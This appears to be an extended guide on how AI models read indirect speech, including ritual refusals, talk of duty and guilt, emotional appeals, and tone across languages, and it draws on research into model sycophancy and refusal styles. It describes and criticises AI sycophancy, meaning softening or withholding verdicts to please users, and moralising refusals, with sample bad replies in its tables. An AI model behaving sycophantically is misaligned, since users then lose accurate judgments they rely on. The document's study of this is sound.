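1. Treat anything short of a clear yes as a no for now, including a vague promise or a change of subject.
2. Don't ask for a reason or make the user confirm the refusal. "So that's a no?" forces them to say what they were avoiding.
3. If the user might not know how to accept later, tell them once, in a statement that needs no reply.
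4. Don't raise the offer again unless the user does or the facts change.

### Users who expect a second offer

This rule has a drawback for someone who declines out of courtesy and waits for the assistant to insist. They may think the first offer was insincere, or go without help they wanted. Telling them they can always ask doesn't fully solve the problem, since their manners may discourage asking openly.

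The assistant can help by making its offer as easy as possible to accept. If it says "The conclusion can be shortened at any point", the user still has to make a request. A "Shorten" button beside the conclusion, or a suggested one-word reply, is closer to a standing offer. The user can accept it without appearing to have changed their mind, or ignore it if they meant no.

The assistant can also respond to the reason for the refusal. If a user says they don't want to cause trouble, the assistant can truthfully say that shortening the text is no trouble, which removes the obstacle without asking the question again. If the user says they like the conclusion as it is, the assistant should leave it alone.

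A user's own record can justify an exception. If someone has twice declined a small edit and then accepted it when the assistant said it was no trouble, the assistant has some reason to repeat a similar offer once. Writing in Persian is weaker evidence because, although it makes taarof more likely, none of these tests measured whether people practise taarof with software, and someone may drop the custom when there is no host to consider. The assistant should still get the user's approval before taking an irreversible action, even if the user has a clear record of ritual refusals.

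Some users will still not get something they wanted under this rule. That is acceptable when the loss is a slightly longer conclusion, because the alternative is to press everyone who meant what they said.

### Three replies to two offers

Suppose an assistant offers to trim the conclusion of a report, which the user could easily undo. In another conversation, it offers to send the finished report to a client, which the user couldn't undo. The table shows how the assistant might respond to the same three replies to each offer.

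| User's reply | After offering to trim the conclusion | After offering to send the report |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe later" | "Fine." | "Fine. It's in your drafts and will stay there until you send it." |
| "You needn't trouble yourself" | "It's no trouble. 'Trim' is enough if you want it, and otherwise I'll leave it as it is." | "It's no trouble, but I'll leave it in your drafts. It's ready whenever you want to send it." |
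| "I'll think about it" | "Fine." | "It's in your drafts. The client asked for it by 5 pm on Friday." |

"Maybe later" is one of the most common ways to say no while leaving the subject open. The assistant should treat it as a refusal for now and not set a reminder to ask again in an hour. If the assistant had offered to email a report, it also shouldn't schedule the email, because the user hasn't given a time or permission to choose one.

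"You needn't trouble yourself" is the most likely of the three to be a ritual refusal, because the user mentions the assistant's effort and not their own wishes. It could equally be a polite way to end the matter. If the assistant replies that the edit is no trouble, a user who wants it can accept, and one who doesn't can ignore the reply. If the user then writes "Well, if you're sure", the assistant can trim the conclusion, since a mistake is easy to reverse. The same words wouldn't be enough permission to send the report, so the assistant should leave the sending to the user.

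"I'll think about it" is often a soft refusal when the offer is trivial, because few people need time to decide whether to shorten a conclusion. If the assistant has offered to send a report to a client, the user may really want to think, perhaps because they haven't checked the figures or aren't sure the client should see them yet. The assistant doesn't have to decide whether the user is refusing, because it leaves the report unsent either way. It mentions the deadline once, in case the user is still deciding. If the user has already mentioned the deadline, repeating it would only add pressure, so "Fine, it's in your drafts" is a better reply.

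## Responding to talk of duty, debt and guilt

"You needn't trouble yourself" declines an offer by mentioning the trouble it would cause, but users also mention trouble, duty and debt when they aren't declining anything. Sometimes they direct this wording at the assistant, as in "You have to help me" or "I'm so sorry to bother you again," and the assistant may react to the wording and neglect what the user needs. At other times they report an obligation of their own, such as "I have to lend my cousin the money," and the assistant may assume it knows how the user feels about the duty.

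### Apologies, demands and thanks

"I'm so sorry to bother you again" is usually a courtesy, of the kind Brown and Levinson call negative politeness. Some people also apologise where others would give thanks. The Japanese word *sumimasen* can express either, and a speaker may carry the habit into English. The most useful word in the message is "again", which suggests that the last answer didn't work. The assistant should find out why and fix it, with "No trouble" at most as a preface. Replying "There's no need to apologise!" corrects the user's manners and may prompt another apology from someone who apologises out of habit.

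Some users do feel guilty about asking. They may stop when the discomfort of another request seems to outweigh the value of the answer, much as other users accept unwanted offers because refusing feels worse. The assistant can truthfully tell users who feel guilty, once, that another version takes only a few seconds.

"You have to help me" often expresses urgency. If the user's presentation starts in ten minutes, the assistant should give the fix first and explain later. Claude's constitution discusses a similar case, in which a user says their boss will fire them if they can't fix some code. It says Claude should notice the stress and consider whether to address it, without being paternalistic or dishonest. The best response is probably to skip an opening paragraph of sympathy, which would give the user more to read, fix the code, and then, if it seems useful, offer to draft a note asking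 for more time.

"After everything I've told you" is harder to interpret. The user may believe that confiding in the assistant has earned them a favour. They may also be complaining that it has forgotten something, for example if it suggests an expensive restaurant after they said that money was tight. In that case the assistant should admit its mistake and correct it, but it can do so without agreeing that it owes the user a favour.

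| Message | Accepts a debt | Scolds the user | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to bother you again. The table still won't fit." | "I'm the one who should be sorry. I owe you a proper answer." | "Please stop apologising." | "No trouble. Try turning the page to landscape." |
| "You have to help me, this is due at noon." | "I promise I won't let you down." | "I don't have to do anything, but I'll try." | "Paste in what you have, and tell me which part is furthest from finished." |
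| "After everything I've told you, you suggest a restaurant?" | "You trusted me, and I failed you." | "Telling me things doesn't entitle you to special treatment." | "You said money was tight, and I missed that. Here are three cheap dinners to cook at home." |

An assistant that accepts a debt to a user may seem ungrateful the next time it has to refuse something. Accepting the debt also encourages the user to think that guilt gets better results. The assistant shouldn't claim that users owe it anything either. For example, it pressures a user if it says "After all the work we've put into this" to keep them from abandoning a draft.

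Thanks usually need only a short reply. A user who writes "Thank you, you've been so patient with me" is probably finishing the conversation, so "You're welcome" is enough. If the assistant adds another offer, the user has to refuse it before they can leave.

### Why an emotional appeal doesn't change what is allowed

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a payslip showing a salary they don't earn, and adds, "If you don't do this, my children and I will be on the street by Friday." The deadline and the children affect what help the family needs, but the payslip would still be a forgery. The assistant should refuse to make it in one sentence, then use the rest of the reply to help the family avoid homelessness, perhaps by drafting a letter asking the landlord for more time and explaining how to find emergency housing advice. It shouldn't accuse the tenant of manipulation, because the story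 may well be true.

OpenAI has a rule about such appeals in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. The company ranks instructions by authority, with its firmest rules at the top and users' instructions lower down. A lower-ranking message can't change how the model interprets a higher-ranking rule, whether the message contains a command, a logical argument or a moral one. The Spec's example of a moral argument is a claim that thousands of people will die if the model doesn't comply. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, but the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this rule.

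One reason for the rule is that an assistant usually can't check the user's story, and a false appeal is as easy to type as a true one. Another is fairness, because people differ in how readily they plead, just as they differ in how readily they ask. If pleading worked, someone who finds it shameful would get less help than someone in the same situation who doesn't.

Some appeals are true, and following the rule may then hurt someone. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that firm rules can lead to poor outcomes in situations nobody anticipated, and that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. But they also point out that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate. The risk of harm is a good reason to have few firm rules and to write them with emergencies in mind, but a weaker reason to relax a rule for whoever writes the most moving message.

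Most of what users want doesn't require an exception. Many of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that users can change by asking. OpenAI also commits to giving people easy access to reliable safety-critical information, so someone who needs to know what to do about an overdose shouldn't have to plead for it.

People have also used emotional wording to get better answers to ordinary questions. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Cheng Li, Jindong Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts for 45 tasks. They reported relative improvements of 8% on one set of tasks and 115% on another, though a small gain can look large in relative terms when the original score is low.

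Later evidence casts doubt on the popular advice that models do better when the user raises the stakes. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether threatening models or offering them tips improved their answers to difficult academic questions. Neither generally had a significant effect, although some individual answers got better or worse unpredictably. Threats and tips differ from appeals for sympathy, so this isn't an exact replication. If an assistant did give better answers to users who sounded desperate, its developers should treat that as a defect, because calmer users would be getting worse ones.

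### One message, four meanings

Suppose a user is going through their monthly budget with an assistant and writes, "I have to lend my cousin the money." They may have already decided to do it, which makes the loan a fixed expense like rent. They may feel burdened by the loan and want to say so. They may want help making the loan, or hope for permission not to.

The user's next message often shows which they meant:

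| Meaning | What the user writes next | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Settled choice | "So take £500 off my savings." | "Done. That leaves £1,200." |
| Felt burden | "It's always me they ask." | "That sounds tiring." |
| Help doing it | "Where could it come from?" | "The holiday fund would cover it without touching the rent." |
| Permission not to | "I can't really say no, can I?" | "You can. People do turn down family loans, and you could also offer less. I can help you word either." |

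Each of these replies could be wrong if the assistant sent it too early. Saying "You can say no" to a user who has already decided to help implies that they are afraid to refuse. Taking £500 off the savings may make a user who hoped for a way out feel that the matter is closed. Sympathy is a smaller mistake, but it can imply that the cousin is a nuisance when the user is glad to help.

Before it knows what the user means, the assistant could reply, "How much is your cousin asking for? I can work out how it would affect the budget, or help you write a message to them."

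This question fits all four meanings because it is about a fact, and the words "asking for" leave open whether the user will lend anything, so the message to the cousin could say yes or no. "How much are you lending?" would treat the loan as decided, while "Do you want to lend it?" would suggest that the user's wishes matter more than the duty. A user who hopes for permission to refuse might answer, "£2,000, and I've only got £2,300." The assistant can then point out that the loan would leave them £300 for the rest of the month. This gives the user a reason to refuse without telling them what they owe their family.

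If the amount is already in the budget, the assistant can skip the question and give the result. A user who only wanted to grumble can ignore it.

The last meaning is the most delicate because an assistant can't release anyone from a family duty. It doesn't know what the cousin did for the user ten years ago or what the rest of the family will say. It can provide figures, mention options the user may have missed, such as a smaller loan, and make clear that the user can refuse. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and whether to lend to a cousin is plainly such a decision.

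"I should visit my mother" can have the same four meanings, but their likelihoods differ. English speakers can say "I should visit, but I'm not going to", while "I have to visit, but I'm not going to" sounds odd. "Should" is therefore weaker evidence that the user has decided to go, and it is more likely to express guilt. "How far away is she?" is a good first reply. If the answer is six hours by train, the assistant can help plan the trip or suggest a phone call, depending on what else the user says. The verb is less informative when someone writes in a second language, because they may use "have to", "must" and "should" interchangeably.

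### Whether "I have to" means a loss of freedom

Research on duty suggests that an assistant would often be wrong to answer "I have to" with sympathy or a way out. It would tend to do so if it heard the phrase as a mild complaint, as people who value personal choice may.

Joan Miller, David Bersoff and Robin Harwood (1990) asked Indian and American children and adults about situations in which someone failed to help another person. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor, and the person who needed help was the other's child, a friend or a stranger. The Indian participants tended to see the failure to help as a moral matter in every case. The Americans tended to do so only when a life was at stake, or when parents ignored a moderately serious need of their own child. In other cases, they were more likely to see helping as a personal decision. According to LibreTexts' *Cultural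 Issues In Helping*, the Americans offered help more selectively, even to friends.

The same textbook describes a later study by Baron and Miller (2000) in which the groups differed even though a life was at stake. Indian students were more likely to see donating bone marrow as morally required than American students, who were more likely to leave the decision to the donor.

These groups would probably disagree about lending money to a cousin whose car has broken down. "I have to lend my cousin the money" could then be a plain statement of what is right, without implying that the speaker would rather do something else.

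These studies measured what people consider a duty, not how they feel about carrying it out. Buchtel, Ng and colleagues (2018) examined those feelings in *A Sense of Obligation*, comparing people from Confucian-heritage cultures, such as China, with people of Western European heritage. In the first study, 529 participants judged people who acted either from obligation or because they wanted to. Relative to people who wanted to act, Western participants judged obligated people more negatively than Confucian-heritage participants did.

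The next two studies looked at participants' own experience, one through daily diaries from 200 people and the other through 244 people's reports on everyday situations. Confucian-heritage participants saw more overlap between what they had to do and what they wanted to do, and they associated obligation with more positive emotions. But in both groups, wanting to do something went with positive emotions.

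In a later commentary, *The joy of obligation*, Buchtel (2020) argues that culture can make meeting an obligation satisfying, so psychologists shouldn't assume that people naturally experience moral duties as coercion.

The evidence is mixed. Bresnahan and Liu (2014), in *Cultural Differences in Perception of Family Obligation and Request Compliance*, surveyed 205 people in China and 164 in the United States. The Americans saw obligation as less unpleasant than the Chinese participants did, and saw strong obligation as more benevolent. The study is a draft and deserves less weight than the published work, but it is a good reason not to replace the assumption that duty is a burden with the assumption that only Westerners find it one.

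*Feeling called to care*, an interview study from the Netherlands, also shows how much people can differ within one country. Family members who looked after seriously ill relatives at home described feeling both love and duty. Some kept a promise to provide care whether or not they still felt love. One daughter called caregiving part of her moral duty to a mother who had taken care of her. Several people from family-oriented cultures spoke of repaying their parents, but one woman rejected this way of describing her Islamic culture. She said she had cared for her father out of love and honour, so an assistant that guessed her motive from her background would have been wrong.

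"I have to" is therefore poor evidence that someone feels unfree, and knowing the user's nationality doesn't make it much better.

### When someone is being forced

An assistant that treats every family duty as a custom to respect may overlook a user whose family is threatening them.

Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, similarly criticizes psychologists who divide cultures into those based on rights and those based on duties. She argues that respect for "a culture" often assumes that its members share one point of view, which leaves out those who resent its rules or want to change them. She also cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Oyserman and colleagues, which found that differences between supposedly individualistic and collectivistic societies were neither large nor systematic.

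For example, in the earlier study *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*, Wainryb and Turiel (1994) interviewed 88 men and teenage boys from Druze and Jewish communities in Israel about family conflicts, some of which involved a husband or father objecting to what his wife, daughter or son was doing. The Druze participants gave husbands and fathers more power over wives and daughters, but people in both groups also believed strongly in personal entitlements. In a second study, Druze women and girls accepted men's power as legitimate, but they also recognised its effects on people in subordinate positions and considered the arrangement unfair.

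A user who writes "I have to do what my husband says about the money" may accept the rule and also think it is wrong. An assistant that replies "That's an important value in many families" ignores her possible objection, and one that replies "You don't have to obey him" ignores her possible acceptance. The assistant could instead ask what her husband has said about the money, which lets her say as much as she wants to.

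Some details should make the assistant more concerned. The following list is common sense, not a tested screening tool:

- The user mentions a punishment, such as losing their home, their children or their passport.
- Someone else controls their phone, bank account or documents.
- They have to keep the matter secret.
- They have already said no, and someone overruled them.
- They say they are afraid, or ask how to hide something from the person they owe the duty to.

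A strong sense of duty doesn't normally come with any of these signs. If one appears, the assistant can ask more directly, "What happens if you don't?" Without one, the question might sound like a challenge to the user's values.

Some invented numbers show when an assistant should ask directly about a threat. Suppose 1% of users who write "I have to lend my cousin the money" are under threat, and missing a threat does 50 units of harm. Asking what happens if the user refuses does an average of 1 unit of harm to users who aren't under threat, because some take offence, while asking how much the cousin wants does only 0.1. If either question would reveal the threat, the direct question is worth asking when the chance of a threat is above about 2%, and the question about the amount when it is above about 0.2%. At 1%, the assistant should ask about the amount. A mention of punishment would raise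 the chance far above 2%, and then the assistant should ask what happens if the user refuses. In practice, asking about the amount will miss some threats, so the assistant also has to pay attention to the answer.

If the user says that the cousin needs the money within the hour and has asked them not to phone, the pressure may be coming from a stranger impersonating the cousin. The assistant should suggest that the user call the cousin on a number they already have before sending anything. This is useful advice even if the request is real.

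When a user describes a threat, the assistant should say plainly that it is a threat and offer to help them find local support or work out a safe way to delay. If they are in immediate danger, it should direct them to the emergency services. Someone else may be able to read the conversation, so the assistant should ask early whether the user can discuss the threat there safely.

Attaching a helpline number to every mention of family duty would be a poor substitute for this judgment. Askell and colleagues warn that training Claude to always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics could teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. Users who saw the same number under every question about a loan would also learn to skip it.

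The answer to "What happens if you don't?" will usually be harmless. If the user replies, "Nothing, she'd just be hurt, and she'd do the same for me", the assistant can go back to helping the user find the £500.

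## Adapting the manner without changing the substance

An assistant that adapts to how people speak can go too far and also adapt what it tells them. If a business plan will lose money, the assistant should say so both to a user who orders it to check the plan and to one who apologetically asks whether it has time to look. Accommodation changes only the manner of a reply, while sycophancy changes or withholds facts or judgments to please the user.

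An assistant can distinguish manner from substance by imagining that one user states a need bluntly and another only hints at the same need. The two replies should give the same facts, verdict and risks, and may differ only in order, softening and length.

### One plan, two users

Suppose a user wants to leave their job, rent a workshop and sell coffee by subscription. Each monthly box sells for £20 and costs £15 to make and post, which leaves £5. Rent and other fixed costs come to £2,000 a month. The user expects 150 subscribers and has £15,000 in savings.

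A blunt user attaches the plan and types "Is this any good?" The assistant could reply:

> No. You make £5 a box, so you need 400 subscribers to cover £2,000 a month, and you expect 150. You'd lose £1,250 a month and run out of savings in a year. I wouldn't sign the lease at this price. At £29 a box, 150 subscribers would just cover the costs.

A deferential user sends the same plan with the message "I've put together a little plan. I'm sure it's full of mistakes, so please don't spend long on it." The reply could be:

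> You've listed all your costs, which makes the plan easy to check. You make £5 on each box and the fixed costs are £2,000 a month, so the business needs 400 subscribers to break even. With the 150 you expect, it would lose £1,250 a month and use up your savings in a year. I wouldn't sign the lease with the box at its current price. At £29 a box, 150 subscribers would just cover the costs. I'm happy to work through that with you.

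After reading either reply, the user knows whether the plan would make money, when the savings would run out and whether to sign. The second reply adds a compliment, which is also a judgment, so it has to be true, and the assistant should be willing to say the same to the blunt user.

A third reply fails the test: "What a lovely idea! You might want to look at your subscriber numbers at some point, since growth can be slower than people expect." The warning is true, but the user could read it and still sign the lease that afternoon. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) similarly points out that a sycophantic reply may be factually accurate, and distinguishes sycophancy about facts, judgments and feelings. An assistant can tell the user that their excitement is understandable without agreeing that the plan will work or that 150 subscribers are enough.

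A short reply can leave out details that wouldn't change the user's decision. The test also assumes both users need the same thing. Someone who only wants the spelling checked doesn't need a full review, but the assistant should still mention a problem that could cost them their savings.

### How much models protect face

The best-known measurements of this kind of sycophancy come from Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. A model can protect positive face by affirming what the user thinks or did, and negative face by avoiding correction. Their benchmark has four measures:

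- **Validation:** the reply reassures the user about their feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness:** the reply hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- **Framing:** the reply accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them.
- **Moral sycophancy:** the model takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For the first three, the researchers compared replies from 11 models with answers people had given to the same 3,027 requests for advice. GPT-4o labelled all the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

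| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted framing | 88% | 60% |

The human answers are useful for comparison, but they may not be a good standard. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, quotes a human answer that begins "End it," written to someone with relationship trouble. Few people would want an assistant to be that brusque with everyone.

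For the moral measure, the researchers took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided the poster was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote the story from the other person's side, and the models judged both versions. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

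This measure comes closest to testing whether the substance stays the same, because it compares verdicts on the same conflict. But the rewriting changes more than the point of view. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother calls it a "much-needed night" with coworkers. Someone who heard only one account might reasonably find either person not at fault, so 48% may overstate the problem.

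The models in *ELEPHANT* are also old. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four newer ones, both in the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that developers use. All four were more indirect in the apps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 31 percentage points. The verdicts also changed, which matters more than a change in wording. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides of a conflict 24 percentage points more often in the app, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often in the app (43%) than through the programming interface (82%). The study couldn't identify the cause, though extra instructions in the apps are one possibility. A developer who tests only the underlying model could miss sycophancy that users encounter.

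### Whether indirectness is a fault

The reply to the deferential user opens with a compliment and says "I wouldn't sign" instead of "Don't sign." A judge using the *ELEPHANT* measures might mark this reply as validating, and perhaps as indirect, although it contains everything in the blunt reply. "Great plan, sign the lease today" is direct but much worse. A high indirectness score is therefore a reason to check whether a reply left something out, but it doesn't prove that the reply did.

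Cheng and colleagues write that indirectness may fit politeness norms in some cultures, and they tested models only in English. Klem and Peters also warn that some of the measures may be too broad, because indirect criticism can be appropriately polite.

Cheng and colleagues noted that two of the five measures in the 2025 version, emotional validation and indirect language, concerned how the model expressed itself. The other three concerned content: endorsing the user's behaviour, accepting their framing, and suggesting only ways to cope or reflect when the user needed to act. An assistant can, within reason, vary the first two from user to user, but if the other three vary with the user's manner, it has changed the substance of its response.

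Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, started instead from what readers notice. In three studies, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 items and kept eight, in three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement:** supporting the user's view, and not disagreeing or questioning assumptions.
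- **Obsequiousness:** excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

The first pool included items about hedging, but the final scale has none. This suggests that hedging isn't central to what people perceive as sycophancy, though it doesn't prove that readers find hedging harmless, because the researchers chose items largely on statistical grounds. The softer reply about the coffee plan should score low on uncritical agreement, because it says the plan would lose money and advises against the lease.

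The scale has a different weakness in that it doesn't account for whether the user is right. If the coffee plan were sound, an assistant that said so would score higher for uncritical agreement than one that invented an objection. Rehani and colleagues also found that chatbots that seemed more sycophantic tended to seem more empathetic. A developer who only tried to lower the score could end up with a colder assistant that was no more honest.

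### Corrections in five languages

In some languages, readers may understand an indirect correction better than a direct one. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) provides some evidence for this, along with evidence that models are often too indirect. It tested how seven models respond to factual errors in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers put false statements into requests for something else. For example, a student might ask for search terms about the "fact" that sunspots increase every hundred years, or a professor might ask for papers on it.

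The models pushed back in 65% of their replies to such requests. Four of the seven models explicitly refuted errors less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. In those three languages, most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly, for example by calling a false claim an oversimplification. The models were also less likely to push back when the user attributed a false claim to a textbook than when the user attributed the same claim to a friend.

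The researchers suggest the indirectness fits these languages' reputation as high-context, but the evidence for that classification is weak. Local manners don't fully explain the models' behavior either. Five of the seven used the most praise in Hindi, although earlier research describes compliments as more restrained in South Asia than in the United States.

The researchers then tested the effect on 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of some false statements, read a model's reply to each one, and rated them again. Each reply refuted the statement explicitly, pushed back indirectly, affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly, or only affirmed it.

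For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved the ratings in the right direction. For Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback did. This is a good reason not to treat bluntness as the standard of clarity everywhere, but it is too little evidence for softening every correction in Chinese. There were only about 25 people for each combination of language and type of reply, their responses varied widely, and the Chinese speakers were more highly educated than the others. The study excluded Hindi and Yoruba speakers because the models' replies in those languages often sounded unnatural, so it is unknown whether the models' indirect corrections work in those languages.

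Even after reading an explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 47% of the time and German speakers 44%, compared with 29% for both groups after indirect pushback. One likely reason is that the models' replies to these requests averaged 47 lines, and the pushback appeared in only two or three of those lines. When replies mixed affirmation and pushback, the affirmation usually came first. Many readers may miss a correction in line 30, so a long reply should put it near the top.

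### Whether the user's wording changes the answer

Choi, Hao and colleagues came closer to comparing blunt and indirect users in *Sweet Talkers* (2026). They wrote 300 requests for relationship advice and reworded each one in eight ways, for a total of 2,400 prompts. In one request, the user still feels jealous although their partner keeps reassuring them. Depending on the version, the user makes a statement ("I don't know if I should stop feeling this way"), asks a question, gives a command or uses a conditional sentence. In four of the eight versions, the user also defends their position, for example by adding "I think these feelings are valid."

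The researchers concluded that grammatical form alone made no systematic difference and that the user's implied stance mattered more. Their human ratings leave some doubt about the first conclusion. The table shows how people rated the first replies when the user didn't defend a position.

| User's wording | Indirect: GPT-5 Mini | Indirect: Gemini 3 Flash | Accepted framing: GPT-5 Mini | Accepted framing: Gemini 3 Flash |
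|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 79% | 45% | 87% | 61% |
| Conditional | 68% | 32% | 56% | 46% |
| Question | 77% | 25% | 51% | 40% |
| Command | 59% | 27% | 76% | 51% |

Both models replied indirectly and accepted the user's framing most often when the user made a statement, the form closest to a hint. Replying indirectly more often to indirect users could be harmless accommodation, but questioning their assumptions less often changes the substance of the reply.

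The pattern was less regular when users defended their position, and the ratings are unreliable. People rated 79% of GPT-5 Mini's replies as indirect, while a model acting as judge rated only 23% that way. The table is therefore a reason to run a better test, but it doesn't prove that users who hint get worse advice.

The effect of the user's stance was also inconsistent, changing the substance of two models' replies in opposite directions. After the follow-up question "Are you sure?", people judged that GPT-5 Mini accepted the framing in 65% of its replies to the uncertain statement and 99% of its replies to the self-defending one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 81% and 40%.

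*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of polite and rude prompts. It collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses in English, Hindi and Spanish from five models that are now old, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its prompt set, PLUM, ranges from "I am sorry to bother you, but could you explain how quantum entanglement works?" to plain commands and insults. Some prompts had no conversation history, while others followed polite or rude exchanges.

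The researchers report that politeness can raise the quality of responses by up to 11%, and that the best style is courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. Their statistical tests support only part of this:

- **English:** Only the conversation's history had a significant effect. Responses after a polite history scored 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those after a rude one.
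- **Hindi:** Neither the style of the prompt nor the history had a significant effect.
- **Spanish:** Only the style had a significant effect. Blunt, challenging prompts scored 0.07 higher than friendly ones.

The quality score also averages eight properties, such as coherence, conciseness and readability, none of which measures correctness. A model could give the deferential coffee seller a readable reply with the wrong break-even point and still score well. PLUM therefore shows that tone can affect how well a response reads, but it doesn't show whether polite and rude users get the same facts.

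### How assistants say no

People and models word refusals very differently. Rossi and colleagues found that people often give only a reason and leave the "no" unsaid. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified replies from 16 models to 200 harmful requests. About 90% of the models' refusals were explicit, only 3% led up to the refusal with an explanation, and none hedged.

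The models also apologised less over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%. Models tended to offer other help instead of softening a refusal. They proposed it in 55% of refusals and provided some in 39%.

Explicit refusals are mostly a good thing, because a user who gets a vague one may keep rewording the request or wait for help that isn't coming. Someone who normally hints may find a plain "no" abrupt, but the assistant can soften it with a reason and an alternative while keeping the refusal clear.

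The moral tone is harder to defend. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong, while only 6% cited the model's own rules. Disapproval may suit a request for help with a violent crime, but it also appeared in about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm, where the user may already feel ashamed. Attempts at sympathy could be just as judgmental, such as implying that the user might be mentally ill. Li and colleagues didn't test how users react to any of this, and refusals of harmful requests are a poor guide to how models turn down ordinary ones.

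The sameness test applies to refusals too. Suppose the blunt coffee seller writes, "Change the forecast to 450 subscribers so the bank says yes." The assistant could answer, "I can't present 450 as your forecast when you expect 150. I can add a separate, clearly labelled scenario for 450 subscribers."

The deferential user writes, "I do wish the forecast looked a little healthier for the bank." This may be a request to inflate the figure or just a worry, so the assistant shouldn't accuse the user of anything. It could reply, "I'd keep the forecast at 150, since that's what you expect and the bank will rely on it. I can add a separate scenario to show how the business would do with 450." Both users learn that the forecast will stay at 150, why, and what the assistant can do instead.

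### When softening hides the answer

An assistant can safely soften a reply as long as a sentence in it still states the verdict. The table compares sentences that do this with ones too vague to act on.

| Soft but clear | Too soft |
|---|---|
| "I wouldn't sign the lease at this price." | "It may be worth reflecting on whether now is the right time for a lease." |
| "Your costs look right, but 150 subscribers won't cover them." | "Your costs look great, and there's room to explore the subscriber side." |
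| "I'd keep the forecast at 150, since that's what you expect." | "Forecasts are always tricky to get right." |

Words such as "may" and "might" need care because they can express either doubt or tact. If the assistant writes that the plan "might lose money", the user can't tell whether it is unsure or being kind. The plan certainly loses money with 150 subscribers, so the assistant should say so. It doesn't know how many people will subscribe, and it can express doubt about that: "If you get 150 subscribers, you'll lose £1,250 a month. I can't tell how likely you are to get more."

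When contradicting a user openly would be rude, the assistant can correct them without saying they are wrong. "The business breaks even at 400 subscribers, and the plan has 150" contains no criticism, but it lets the user see the shortfall. If the user replies "Wonderful, then I'll sign tomorrow", they have missed the point, and the assistant should state it more directly: "Please don't sign yet. The plan would lose £1,250 a month."

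The assistant also has less room to soften its reply when the user is about to act. If either coffee seller mentions that they are meeting the landlord in ten minutes, the reply should begin "Don't sign today", and the compliment about the costs can come later. Gratitude shouldn't change the verdict either. A user who writes "You've been so kind, I'm sure you'll love it" may get a warmer first sentence, but the assistant should still say that the plan needs 400 subscribers.

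## Testing and training an assistant

A developer can test whether an assistant serves indirect users as well as direct ones by giving it the same needs in different wordings and comparing the results. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of email assistants, in which a language model reworded requests from three benchmarks while keeping the facts and the right outcome the same. Indirect wording lowered success by 3.2 percentage points on questions about an email archive, and by 22.4 and 10.7 points on two benchmarks of tasks that required software tools. Direct rewordings lowered success by at most 2.6 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the drops. On the tool tasks, the assistants failed mostly by leaving out actions they should have taken, and they took few extra wrong ones.

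However, every item in that test contained a request, so a model could treat every remark as a request without lowering its score, as with READI. The wordings were all in English, and a model wrote them.

### One need in four versions

A better test would include a matched remark, meaning the same words as the hint in a situation where the user wants nothing done. For example:

| Version | Situation | Message |
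|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The report is due tonight, and the introduction is over its word limit | "Shorten the introduction." |
| Conventional request | The same | "Could you shorten the introduction?" |
| Hint | The same | "The introduction feels a bit long." |
| Matched remark | The user submitted the report last week and is rereading it | "The introduction feels a bit long." |

Native speakers of each language should write all four versions from a description of the situation. Translation is a poor substitute because a conventional request in one language may be a plain question in another. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the test by government institutes that included the Farsi refusals discussed earlier, found other problems with translated prompts. The Farsi translators used formal language, although people may chat with an assistant informally.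 One Cantonese prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems no longer tested anything because the evaluators were applying Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

The writer of each test item should record what the user means, and other native speakers should read the item without seeing that note. If they can't tell whether it contains a request, the item belongs in a separate set, where the right response is to ask or to show a version. Discarding these items would make the test too easy. On one of the email benchmarks, only 64 of 90 indirect wordings passed the researchers' checks, so the hardest hints may be missing from the results.

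The versions should also be similar in length, because differences in length spoiled Braun's test of Japanese refusals.

### Four measures

- **Requests recovered:** the share of needs for which the assistant does the task, shows a version or offers to do it. The developer calculates this separately for direct requests, conventional requests and hints.
- **Requests invented:** the share of matched remarks to which the assistant responds in any of those ways.
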